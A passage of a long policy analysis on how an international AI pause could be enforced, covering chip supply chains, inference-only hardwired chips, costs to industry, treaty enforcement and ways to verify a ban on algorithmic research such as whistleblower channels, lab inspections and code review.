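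Memory and packaging are narrower targets. Most AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Packaging joins the memory and processor into one unit, and TSMC does much of that work as well. Phones generally need neither this memory nor this kind of packaging, so limiting either would reduce the supply of today's AI chips without affecting most other electronics.

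Eichengreen and his co-authors also list refined rare earths, which only a few countries supply, and high-purity quartz, which comes from a few places. China refines most of the world's rare earths, so it has some power over the chip supply chain as well as being vulnerable to disruptions in it.

The supplement estimates that even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to replicate the chip supply chain. This is plausible for the best chips, but China already makes useful AI chips without the best chipmaking machines.

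### China's own production

ASML has never had permission to sell extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to China, so Chinese factories make AI chips with an older type. Fithian told Nautilus that China can build these second-best machines itself but still needs other components from abroad.

Huawei's output is small. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls* put the company's expected capacity for 2026 at 750,000 chips, shared among all Chinese AI companies. In leaked comments to investors, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 Huawei Ascend 950 chips to train a frontier model but Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years and called it "basically unsolvable" for now.

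Chinese companies also use foreign chips. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the developer of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, had trained it on Nvidia chips that were either in China illegally or in Thailand and used remotely. If Nvidia stopped producing chips, this supply would end too.

Fithian says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that China had slightly more at the end of 2025, but the gap was small enough that OpenAI may well have overtaken China since.

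Even China's small output would matter over a long halt. Based on Epoch AI's forecast of its share, Huawei will produce less than a million H100-equivalents in 2026. But at a million a year, China would have 10 million after ten years, roughly what the United States had at the end of 2025. A limit imposed only through ASML and TSMC would therefore greatly slow China but not stop it. A ten-year halt would require inspectors to have access to Chinese factories, so China would have to agree.

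### Tracking every new chip

The mildest proposal would not limit chip production. As in MIRI's drafts, inspectors would track each new chip to a monitored data centre, and companies could keep running existing models.

This design costs the industry little and gives inspectors a reliable record of every chip made after it starts. It does not help them find older chips, and the stock of chips a government would have if it expelled the inspectors grows each year.

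Monitoring becomes more intrusive if existing models turn out to be dangerous. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on MIRI's draft agreement, says that inspectors would then have to monitor inference, either by detecting prohibited work, such as AI research or biological weapons development, or by checking that chips run only approved models. They would also have to monitor even small groups of chips if those chips could run a dangerous model.

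*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) sorts methods of verifying and enforcing AI agreements and compares eight earlier proposals. Its companion summary, *Is a pause enforceable?*, suggests that every policy may have a breakdown point, a training-run size below which governments can no longer enforce the rules. Better training methods bring dangerous runs closer to that point. Tracking new chips can limit the size of hidden groups of chips, but it can't stop better training methods from making small groups dangerous.

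### Stopping production or construction

Itay Knaan Harpaz, a technology executive, argues in *We need a hardware moratorium now* (2026) that tracking isn't enough. He proposes a complete halt to the production and sale of new AI chips for training in data centres, enforced through export controls on lithography machines and agreements with chipmakers. Ideas and code spread freely, and he thinks people can hide a data centre but not an advanced chip factory, which costs more than $20 billion and takes years to build.

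Restricting the halt to chips "for training" would be hard, because an Nvidia chip can train a model one week and run one for customers the next. In practice, the halt would have to cover nearly all of today's AI chips, including those that companies buy for inference.

Existing chips are the larger problem. Knaan Harpaz accepts that they may be enough for dangerous training, but says that a moratorium would prevent the next generation of runs. He also told a reader that he didn't believe anyone could verify limits on software or compute. If he is right, a production halt would still leave a great deal of danger. A country with a tenth of the 40 million H100-equivalents that will probably exist by the end of 2026 could complete a run of 10²⁸ FLOP in 72 days. Stopping production makes sense as part of a halt if inspectors can also check what existing chips are doing, but it can't replace those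 checks.

American politicians have focused on data centres. In June 2026, Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national moratorium on AI data centres, according to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. A bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would ban building more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports, according to Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*.

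A ban on building large data centres is easier to enforce than most rules about AI because satellites can see their power lines and cooling equipment. A site could generate its own electricity, but according to the book's supplement, 10,000 of the most advanced chips would need about one tanker truck of diesel a day, and 200,000 would need 20. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, so an American ban would affect most current buyers.

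But factories in Taiwan could still make AI chips, and developers would have a strong reason to build elsewhere. The export restriction would hinder them only where American law applies to the chips or the companies. Without similar laws in other countries, the bill would probably move much of the growth abroad. It could still be a useful first step if other governments saw it as a sign that the United States was willing to restrain itself.

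### The hardwired pause

The October plan is meant to limit training while letting AI services keep growing. For about ten years, factories would make inference-only chips instead of chips that can train frontier models. As the new chips arrived, governments would retire the old ones.

The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each is confident that the other is pausing too. Holliday told Nautilus that the United States could also pause alone for a while, which might interest China in joining, but his group expects the pause to last the full ten years only if both countries are in the agreement.

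#### What an inference-only chip can compute

Training and inference share much of their arithmetic, but training also requires running a backward pass and storing the changed weights. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that in a large training run every chip has to share its results before the next step can begin. A designer could make a chip bad at training by obstructing any of these operations.

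The surest method is to build the model's weights into the chip. Taalas, a Canadian start-up that AMD bought in August 2026 according to *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026), has made such a chip, called the HC1. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, the factory permanently etches the 8 billion weights of one of Meta's small Llama models into the silicon. A little ordinary memory holds the conversation and, optionally, an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model's behaviour. Taalas says the chip draws about 200 watts and produces about 17,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a second for one user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200. Nobody had independently tested those figures when AI Central published them.

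Nobody can use such a chip to train a different model from scratch, because there is nowhere to put the new weights. It is not yet known whether the method works for frontier models. Today's largest have around a trillion weights, so one copy would need about 125 chips as dense as the HC1. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed hardware for models of this size makes economic sense, and cites a proposed design with a predicted thousandfold gain in energy efficiency over ordinary chips. It also notes that fixing the weights removes only part of the overhead of moving data around a chip.

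A less drastic design would let owners load different models but give the chip much less arithmetic capacity. A model writes text one token at a time, and the chip spends most of that time fetching data from memory. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) reports that an ordinary AI chip uses less than 10 per cent of its arithmetic capacity while generating text. A chip with the usual memory but a twentieth of the arithmetic capacity might therefore generate text nearly as fast, while training a model would take 20 times as many chips.

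That factor of 20 isn't enough by itself, because ten million such chips would have the arithmetic capacity of 500,000 ordinary ones. The designer would also have to slow the connections between chips. Inference also has a stage that needs a lot of arithmetic. Before a model generates any output, it processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the arithmetic units fully busy, as AI Central's *Tools For The Job* explains. A long document or a large body of code needs even more arithmetic at this stage. Chipmakers have begun to use separate hardware for the two stages, so an authority could permit low-arithmetic chips for generating output and keep a smaller set of ordinary chips for processing prompts. It would have to monitor the ordinary chips closely because they could also be used for training.

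The authority could also require a lock that lets a chip run only approved models, an option Holliday mentions. The lock would work with either design and would stop the owner from loading a model trained in secret. But someone would have to keep it secure for ten years against owners, including governments, who physically possess the chip.

A chip's label is a poor guide to whether it can train models. Cerebras's very large chips are known mainly for fast inference, but customers can also train models on them. In *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on phone processors whose software supports only inference, using the phone's main processor for the parts that the inference processor couldn't do. They adjusted small adapters on small models over several hours, which is very far from training a frontier model. Still, the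 result suggests that any restriction on training has to be in the chip's physical design, because software that merely omits a training function can be rewritten.

#### Training that consists mostly of inference

Developers now do much of their post-training by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make successful approaches more likely. Producing the attempts uses inference compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, says that the consequences of growing inference compute depend crucially on whether companies use it to serve customers or for training inside the lab.

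Inference-only chips could thus do much of the computing in a training run. If, for illustration, nine-tenths of the computing went into generating the model's attempts at tasks, the developer would need only a tenth as many training-capable chips. A hardwired pause that allowed billions of fast inference chips and a small number of old training-capable ones could leave developers a way to keep training models.

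Chips with fixed weights narrow this gap considerably. Reinforcement learning changes the model after every round, and the next attempts should come from the changed model, but a chip like the HC1 would keep producing attempts from the original. Adapters could make some of the changes, so the authority might want to forbid them or approve each one. Locking more flexible chips to approved models would have much the same effect, because every round creates a new, unapproved set of weights.

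None of these designs prevents someone from distilling an approved model on whatever ordinary chips remain.

#### Models that grow old

A model that nobody can retrain gradually becomes less useful, because it lacks information about recent events and hackers have years to study its weaknesses. ETN's *Raudalle poltettu LLM on äärimmäisen nopea*, a Finnish trade article on the HC1, points out that owners can't correct or replace a burned-in model without making a new chip.

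This problem would be smaller under a pause. Eichengreen and his co-authors say that fixed-model chips have had limited appeal because better models appear so often, and that a pause would remove this drawback. Software can also add recent documents to the prompt or filter the model's answers. But if someone discovered a serious flaw in a model etched into millions of chips, the authority would have to either leave the chips in use or scrap them. A chip that accepts new approved weights avoids that choice, but it gives weaker protection. Ordinary customers might want chips that can be updated, but a cautious authority should prefer fixed ones for most uses.

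#### Retiring the old chips

Inference-only chips for frontier models don't yet exist in large numbers, so the pause would begin with the hardware that companies have now. Fithian says governments would need to register the vast majority of training-capable chips and verify that they aren't training, for example by checking that their owners have set them up to make training hard. Lifland and colleagues suggest a related stopgap for the United States, which would require AI companies to use all their computing power to run inference for outside customers.

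At 2026 production levels, factories would need about 1.6 years to replace 40 million H100-equivalents, if the new chips had the same capacity for inference. Designing the new chips and converting the factories might add one or two years. On fairly optimistic assumptions, then, the halt would still rely on inspecting existing chips for roughly its first three years.

Fithian thinks inspectors would find those chips through business records. An American company that buys $10 million worth of computers will almost certainly report the purchase, because it would otherwise lose a large tax deduction. This is a good argument for legitimate companies, but it hardly applies to chips smuggled into China, whose owners had good reason to avoid leaving records. The article in Mint concedes that countries might not be able to sustain a pause without a sufficiently complete census.

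Retired chips would also have to be unusable, since a stockpile of them would keep breakout time short. Some could go to what Eichengreen and his co-authors call "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work.

After the changeover, a government that left the agreement would have to start making training-capable chips again. This would probably take months, since the factories would still exist, rather than the decade that MIRI's drafters expect if the industry is dismantled. The government would then need more time to make enough chips and train on them. A breakout time of a year or two seems a reasonable guess for a country that controls advanced factories, compared with weeks for one that holds 10 million of today's chips.

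#### What the United States and China would have to verify

Each government would need to know that the other's factories made only permitted designs and that the finished chips matched those designs. For fixed-weight chips, inspectors could compare the patterns a factory prints with an approved set and test a sample of the finished chips. They would also need to check imports of chipmaking equipment, the register of old chips, how those chips are used until they are retired, and the work done at any scientific preserve.

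Much of this requires access to factories that China and the United States consider strategic and that hold valuable trade secrets. China would have to admit foreign inspectors to Huawei's suppliers. The United States would need the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and others, because most of the supply chain lies outside its borders.

Fithian argues that inspectors don't need to catch small violations. He estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. According to the Mint article, a cheater who wanted to go well beyond Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to pretend to be using them for something else, such as paid inference. He acknowledges that the verification tools are still in development and will probably take some time to become reliable.

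### Who would bear the costs

Companies building AI infrastructure have committed large sums on the assumption that demand for computing will keep growing. McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft will together make more than $700 billion in capital investments in 2026, mostly for AI. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August, many of them lasting years. A limit on chip production could prevent suppliers from fulfilling some of these contracts, and courts or governments would have to decide who bears the loss.

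Nvidia would be hit hardest by a complete stop, since AI chips bring in most of its revenue. Investors have already shown some concern about much weaker measures. On the Monday after Amodei's September essay on pacing, Nvidia's shares fell 3 per cent, AMD's 4 per cent, Intel's 6 per cent and those of SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, 11 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). An analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis told the newspaper that a pause in new development wouldn't cause a material slowdown, because companies would keep selling access to existing models. That reasoning applies to a halt on training, but a halt on chip production would also limit how many customers those models could serve.

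Knaan Harpaz expects a moratorium to cost trillions of dollars and probably cause a recession. He cites estimates that AI investment accounted for 20 to 40 per cent of American economic growth in 2025, and notes that ordinary people are exposed through their pensions. Such estimates may overstate the effect on the United States, because a chip imported from Taiwan counts as investment but is then subtracted from GDP as an import. Taiwanese chipmakers would bear more of the loss directly.

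A hardwired pause should cost much less, because most of the demand for chips would remain. *AI inference needs new hardware*, a blog post by the chip company Normal Computing, cites a Deloitte estimate that inference made up half of AI computing in 2025 and would reach two-thirds in 2026. Nvidia could design inference-only chips too, though it would lose much of its advantage in linking chips together for training. The owners of old chips would lose more. At $30,000 each, the 2025 price of an H100, a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents would have cost $1.2 trillion. The real figure is lower, because newer chips cost less for the same computing power. Many of the chips would also have lost much of their value by the time they were retired.

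The effect on Taiwan and South Korea would depend on which inference-only design was adopted. Taiwan's factories could make either kind, and TSMC already makes the HC1. But the HC1 needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, so if chips like it replaced today's, South Korea's memory makers would lose a large export market and TSMC would lose packaging work. Low-arithmetic chips with a lot of memory would instead benefit South Korea's memory makers. South Korea's government would therefore have a strong interest in the agreement's technical details, as would the Netherlands if fewer factories needed ASML's best machines.

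Some scientists use AI chips for weather models, physics simulations and medical imaging. These scientists are a small part of the market, but a production halt would leave them competing for a fixed and ageing supply. Scientific preserves would help those who could get access. People who buy phones and laptops might benefit, because chipmakers would have more capacity for other products.

A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten objected strongly to the idea of phone and laptop chips that can't train AI, because the manufacturer would then control what people could do with their own machines. The October plan mainly concerns data-centre chips, but cheaper and faster consumer hardware could eventually create pressure to extend it to home computers.

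Eichengreen and his co-authors also warn that if new frontier models are forbidden, companies whose models are already approved would face no new competitors and could charge users high prices unless governments regulate them.

### Whether governments could enforce a limit

Critics of a treaty often cite the spread of nuclear weapons. Five states had them when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that four more have acquired them since. It argues that American protection of allies limited their spread more than the treaty did, and that determined states such as North Korea and Pakistan ignored the treaty.

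Four more states have acquired nuclear weapons in over half a century, fewer than many people feared, and three of them never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But critics are right that a treaty alone doesn't restrain a government that feels threatened. Members of a chip agreement would need to believe they were safer inside it, and the United States would probably have to offer something to countries that gave up their own AI industries.

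Eichengreen and his co-authors reply that governments would be in a repeated game, in which a country that cheats for an immediate gain risks losing more later when cooperation collapses. This is a standard result, but it holds only if others detect cheating in time to respond and the gain isn't decisive. If a government believed that one secret training run would give it a permanent advantage, the threat of future losses would do little to deter it.

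In a worked example by Gan, a pause lasts 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost makes cooperation impossible from the start. The example assumes that compute keeps growing. A limit on chip production should help sustain cooperation because it would slow that growth, and because a few factories would probably be cheaper to monitor than many data centres.

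Other objections concern whether governments would want to try. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, calls the fears of catastrophe totally unfounded, and Trump says that the United States has to keep improving its AI to stay ahead of China. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* suggests that the world may already have lost the power to stop AI's advance and should concentrate on governing its use. Holliday agrees that political will may be the hardest part of the plan. He expects it to grow if AI-enabled attacks damage essential infrastructure. This is plausible, but governments might equally respond by racing to build better defences.

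### Ten years and training efficiency

Eichengreen and his co-authors say that a hardwired pause could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how quickly training becomes more efficient. Fithian's estimate for Astra allows a rough check. If 100,000 chips could train Astra in about five months and methods become r times as efficient each year, a hidden project with N chips of the same type could match that run after

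t = ln(100,000 / N) / ln(r)

years. The last column is for a model that would need ten times as much training compute as Astra with today's methods.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (r) | Match Astra with 10,000 hidden chips | Match Astra with 1,000 hidden chips | Ten times Astra with 1,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12.6 years | 25 years | 38 years |
| 1.5 | 5.7 years | 11 years | 17 years |
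| 2 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |

Ten thousand hidden chips is a demanding but realistic case, given how many chips smugglers have already moved. A project of that size would stay below Astra's level for ten years only if efficiency grew by no more than about 1.26-fold a year. If research continued legally with its present resources, gains of 1.5- to 3-fold a year would be more likely at first, and the pause would protect against a new Astra for two to six years. It would be easier to stop a hidden project from getting well beyond Astra's level, which is the case the plan focuses on.

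The phase-out itself could slow this progress. Researchers need training-capable chips for experiments, and as those chips disappeared, most would have to apply for time at a scientific preserve or use consumer hardware. No other production proposal removes existing research machines in this way. If research effort fell by 90% as a result, efficiency might grow only 1.1- to 1.3-fold a year, which would make ten years credible even with 10,000 hidden chips.

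That slowdown would come only after the old chips were gone, and it might be incomplete. Two-thirds of the published innovations that Barnett examined each needed less than 10²² FLOP of experiments, which 16 H100s can do in under three weeks. Theoretical work needs no chips at all, and inference-only chips would still let AI models propose and analyse new methods. The ten-year figure is therefore reasonable only if the census is good and algorithmic progress slows to well below its recent rate. The article in Mint proposes no restriction on research to ensure that progress slows that much.

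## How a ban on algorithmic research could be verified

A government that stopped its own algorithmic research would want evidence that its rivals had stopped theirs. This evidence is harder to get than a count of chips. Advanced chip factories are hard to hide, but about half of the innovations that Barnett traced needed fewer than eight H100s. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) says he knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

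An algorithmic advance is hard to detect because it may be only a few lines of code, or an idea that one person can remember. Legal work can also look much like restricted research, because a team building a model for drug discovery uses the same tools, chips and skills as a team trying to make general models stronger.

Inspectors do have some advantages. People who want to improve frontier models eventually need many chips to test their methods at full scale. Researchers usually keep notes and logs, which investigators could find. Most people also obey the law. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative. If efficiency has been growing threefold a year, the equation used earlier implies that it would then grow by a factor of about 1.0 to 1.3 a year.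 But the people who continued would include those with the most reason to hide their work and the most help hiding it, especially anyone working for a government.

Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, lists 28 mechanisms that could help verify a ban. He considers three kinds of violator: a government with a secret project, a well-known company that mostly follows the rules, and independent researchers with few resources.

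### Interviewing and tracking researchers

Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who work in neighbouring fields, and track where they work. Interviews might produce contradictory accounts, and employment records might show that several specialists had left for an employer nobody could identify.

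A single interview isn't very intrusive, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at chemical plants. Tracking someone's jobs for the length of a halt is much more intrusive. Neither method works well on people who lie or people officials don't know about. Scher suggests adding lie detectors, but only to decide who needs a closer look, since their reliability for screening is not scientifically established.

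The draft also lets the researcher's own government oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That protects the researcher from foreign officials, but few people would accuse their government of running a secret project with one of its representatives listening.

The drafters mention a gentler precedent, the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 kept former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs so that they would have less reason to sell their skills. A halt would put many AI researchers out of work, and paying them to do something else would cost much less than finding them later.

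### How many people could contribute

Interviews and tracking are practical only if they cover fairly few people. MIRI estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research.

The lower figure comes from published credits. Six developers each listed the contributors to one of their models, for a total of 2,708 people, ranging from 168 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. Anthropic and xAI don't publish comparable lists, so the drafters round the total up to about 5,000 technical staff at the top companies. They think only a few hundred of them are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable overall estimate.

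All these figures are based on the assumption that people do the research. When MIRI's drafters wrote their notes in August 2025, it wasn't obvious to them that existing AI systems could advance the field much. A year later, Claude models led 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work, under human supervision.

Help from AI models makes a list of experts less useful. A competent programmer who isn't on the list can now have a model reproduce published methods. A secret project can also manage with fewer people, which leaves fewer who might talk to an inspector.

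The estimate still holds for the people who decide what to try, since OpenAI's agents did very little high-level planning. In late 2026, a list of tens of thousands of names would probably include most of the people who could lead an attempt to advance frontier AI, but it would leave out many who could usefully work on one.

Verifying a ban by monitoring researchers may not work for much longer. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. After that, he says, "only compute is needed". Inspectors would then have to monitor models and chips instead of people. Monitoring these raises fewer moral and legal objections, but AI systems are easy to copy, and some of the smaller ones run on home computers.

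Scher suggests preventing such systems from being built. An agreement could, for example, require that computer code make up no more than 5 per cent of a new model's training data, and that the model score below a set level on tests of AI research. These rules would not affect models that already exist, and nobody can yet prove that a model lacks a skill. If public models are six to eight months behind the best private ones, as the September breakout proposal estimates, then by April 2027 anyone will be able to download a model about as good as Anthropic's August 2026 models. A head-count from 2025 is therefore a reasonable basis for a halt only if the halt begins soon, rather than in a few years.

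### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers top Scher's list of ways to find secret projects. They can reveal a project that nobody suspected, and a reporting channel intrudes on almost no one. The channel fails when staff are loyal or afraid, or know too little about their work to realise it is illegal.

The usual model for rewarding whistleblowers is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) notes that the number of tips it receives has increased dramatically. But a government with a secret project is unlikely to pay a fine, so the other members of the agreement would have to fund the rewards. *An International Agreement* also promises asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and cancels any contract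 that forbids them to speak.

Employees also need a safe way to contact inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that employees visit a building that the inspectors secure. They would all stay for the same length of time, so that an employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Inspectors could also ask employees to check what their employer had declared, so that staff could help even if they didn't know whether their work was legal.

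These measures would work best at declared companies, whose employees can go home and meet foreigners, and far less well at a military site in a country that severely punishes disclosure.

### Inspectors inside companies

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep selling their existing models during a halt, but they would still have everything they needed to resume research. Scher suggests stationing full-time auditors at these companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Auditors could attend meetings, read plans and ask what an experiment was for. They would see a lot of confidential work but would not learn about projects elsewhere.

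His list includes several other checks on declared organisations:

| Check | What inspectors examine | What it could reveal | Intrusiveness | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statements | Assurances from five or more employees in different divisions | Staff who refuse to sign | Very low | Organisations that lie competently |
| Advance registration | Research plans | Accidental violations | Moderate | Work that nobody registers |
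| Records on request | Notes, code changes and computing logs | Products that the recorded work doesn't explain | Moderate | Work that nobody recorded |
| Tests of new models | The capabilities of finished models | Gains that permitted methods don't explain | Low | Models that nobody submits |
| Monitoring software | Activity on employees' work devices | Restricted code and experiments | High | Work done elsewhere |
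| Oversight of chip design | Design software and factory output | Better AI chips | Moderate | Research on algorithms |

#### Whole-lab inspection

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a far more thorough form of auditing called whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would have broad access to the offices and data centres of both countries' leading AI companies. They could question staff, examine hardware and read company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but couldn't change anything. Most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of experiments, so much of the monitoring equipment is in place. Inspectors could use AI agents to search the records for possible violations.

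Regulators might begin with the jobs that used the most compute and check whether any were research into stronger models. They could limit how long AI agents work on their own and stop agents from starting training runs. They could also check which skills a set of post-training data was meant to improve, and allow work on safety or medicine while forbidding work on general abilities.

According to AI Frontiers, an unapproved training run would be as hard to hide from such inspectors as an airport takeoff would be from air traffic controllers. This is persuasive for a large run, but a small experiment is less conspicuous, and an inspector would have to understand it well enough to tell whether the method was new.

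Neither the American nor the Chinese government has many people who could verify such a ban. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* reports that the main American agency for testing AI has a yearly budget of only $15 million. In China, many of the best technical experts work at institutes that have no power to demand access to companies' most advanced models or inspect their logs.

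#### Trade secrets and espionage

The obvious objection to inspections is that American and Chinese inspectors would learn how the other country's companies build their models. The United States has more to lose because it is ahead. It is also already worried about theft. In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee that China was running a state-backed campaign to steal American AI technology.

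AI Frontiers argues that the secrets leak anyway. Researchers change jobs and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards, and states can bribe employees or break into networks. Even if a country refused inspections and raced ahead, its rival would probably obtain its methods.

This is partly right, but stealing takes time and usually yields only some of what a company knows, while inspectors could read everything. The main problem for a halt, more than the loss of commercial advantage, is that each country's inspectors could take the other's best methods home to a secret project, which would then need fewer chips. If the research ban held, the damage would at least be limited, because there would be few new methods to learn afterwards.

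AI Frontiers also points out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. But counting warheads doesn't teach inspectors how to build better ones, while examining algorithmic research could teach them how to build better AI.

Software could reduce the leakage. Scher suggests that an AI system could read all of a company's code and tell inspectors only whether it contained restricted research. Inspectors would have to be sure that the system saw all the code, that nobody could trick it and that it could recognize restricted research. They can't yet be sure of any of this, which is why AI Frontiers prefers human inspectors. A sensible compromise would be to let software do the routine review and call in people only when it flagged something. That would limit what inspectors learned, but they would still miss any restricted research the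 software failed to flag.

The two governments are far from either arrangement. Even their channel for reporting serious AI incidents wasn't operational by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

### Checking chips, code and data

Inspectors could also check what declared chips are computing for signs of restricted research. The least intrusive way is to take measurements such as a data centre's power use and memory traffic. Software can then estimate whether the chips are training a model or running one. This would work well if an agreement banned all training, but most proposals allow some, and inspectors can't tell from power readings whether a permitted training run is testing a new idea.

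Inspectors could check directly for new methods by reviewing the training code. Developers would submit all their code before or during a run, and inspectors, or software acting for them, would look for methods that weren't already known. The list of approved methods in *An International Agreement* would work this way. The review would expose trade secrets unless software did it. Its main benefit is that people who secretly found a better method couldn't use it on the large declared clusters, where it would be most valuable. Scher considers code review one of the most useful checks.

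Training data is harder to judge. Inspectors would first need proof that a developer had used the data it declared. Researchers have proposed methods for this, but they aren't ready. Inspectors would then have to decide whether the data had been improved in a way the agreement forbids. Cruder rules, such as a limit on AI-generated text or a list of permitted subjects, could make this simpler. But they would miss many improvements, which is a serious gap if better data accounts for most of the recent progress in algorithms, as Epoch AI suggests.

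If AI systems do the research, inspectors also have to check inference. Software would scan users' requests and the models' answers for restricted work. AI companies already do this to catch people who want help with biological weapons. They could easily screen for AI research too, but it would be hard to prove to foreign inspectors that they had checked everything. This is the most intrusive check on chips, because it covers the conversations of ordinary users.

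#### Secret data centres

All of these methods apply only to declared chips. Scher concludes that they can't rule out algorithmic progress in secret data centres, or the use of that progress in training there. He calls such sites the most difficult challenge for a research ban. People could test ideas in them, and AI systems could work on new ideas.

Gaps in a chip census matter more for research than for training, because a productive research group may need only eight chips. No realistic census will be accurate enough to rule out eight hidden chips. Checks on declared chips do limit what such a group can achieve, since it could apply its discoveries only to the hardware it had hidden.

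If intelligence agencies suspected a site, other countries could ask to inspect it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the inspected country has no right to refuse, although no country has ever used this power. *An International Agreement* requires access within 24 hours, but only after its Executive Council has approved the inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious flaw, because the agreement's main purpose is to let the two countries check on each other.

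### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it does not ban research or provide for on-site verification. Britain's draft included both provisions, but American and Soviet negotiators removed them, as Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014).

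A few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its bioweapons programme. Smithson (2025) estimates in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that the programme had 40 to 50 sites and about 65,000 staff. Many of the sites also made medicines or veterinary products, and satellites are little help in telling a weapons laboratory from an ordinary one. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

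Most staff in the Soviet biological weapons programme knew only their own part of the work, and those who objected had no reporter or politician to tell. The first high-level defector escaped in October 1989, more than 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. Exposure didn't end the programme. American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to close it as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, while Gorbachev denied that it existed. Russia admitted to it in 1992 and agreed to open its military laboratories, but its negotiators stalled until the talks collapsed in 1996. Leitenberg reported in 2014 that three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

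A secret AI project could be much harder to find than the Soviet one. It might need dozens or hundreds of people instead of 65,000, and it wouldn't need factories or an island for testing weapons. The Soviet case is weaker evidence about an agreement with inspectors. In the 1990s, United Nations inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological weapons programme even though Iraq tried hard to hide it. However, Iraq had just lost a war, and nobody has that kind of leverage over the United States or China.

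Inspections might also have made the Soviet programme harder to justify to its own staff. Smithson writes that scientists at one level of secrecy were told that their work defended against an aggressive American programme, although the United States had ended its programme in 1969. If Soviet inspectors had been visiting American laboratories, fewer scientists might have believed this.

### Published research and secret research

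A government could stop open publication fairly easily by cutting off funding, making high-risk organisations submit papers for review before publication, and punishing those who published anyway. The United States already restricts information about nuclear weapons design and can forbid inventors to publish patent applications that affect national security. Whether it could lawfully do the same for AI research depends on free speech law. Checking that other countries comply would be simple, because anyone can read what their researchers publish. The International Atomic Energy Agency already searches the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work.

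None of this would stop a secret government project, which would not try to publish its research. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways of finding one. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and other means of surveillance, and an AI agreement could do the same. But satellite images would reveal little about a project that fits in an office and a small server room.

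Stopping publication would still slow a secret project, because its members would have to make every new discovery themselves. Suppose that 50 people continued in secret, or 1 per cent of the 5,000 technical staff that MIRI estimates work at the top companies. If research effort is proportional to staff, the equation used earlier gives them an efficiency gain of at most 1.6-fold in five years. A state project with 500 people would gain 1.5- to 3.5-fold. If everyone continued to work and publish as they do now, the gain would be 6- to 14-fold.

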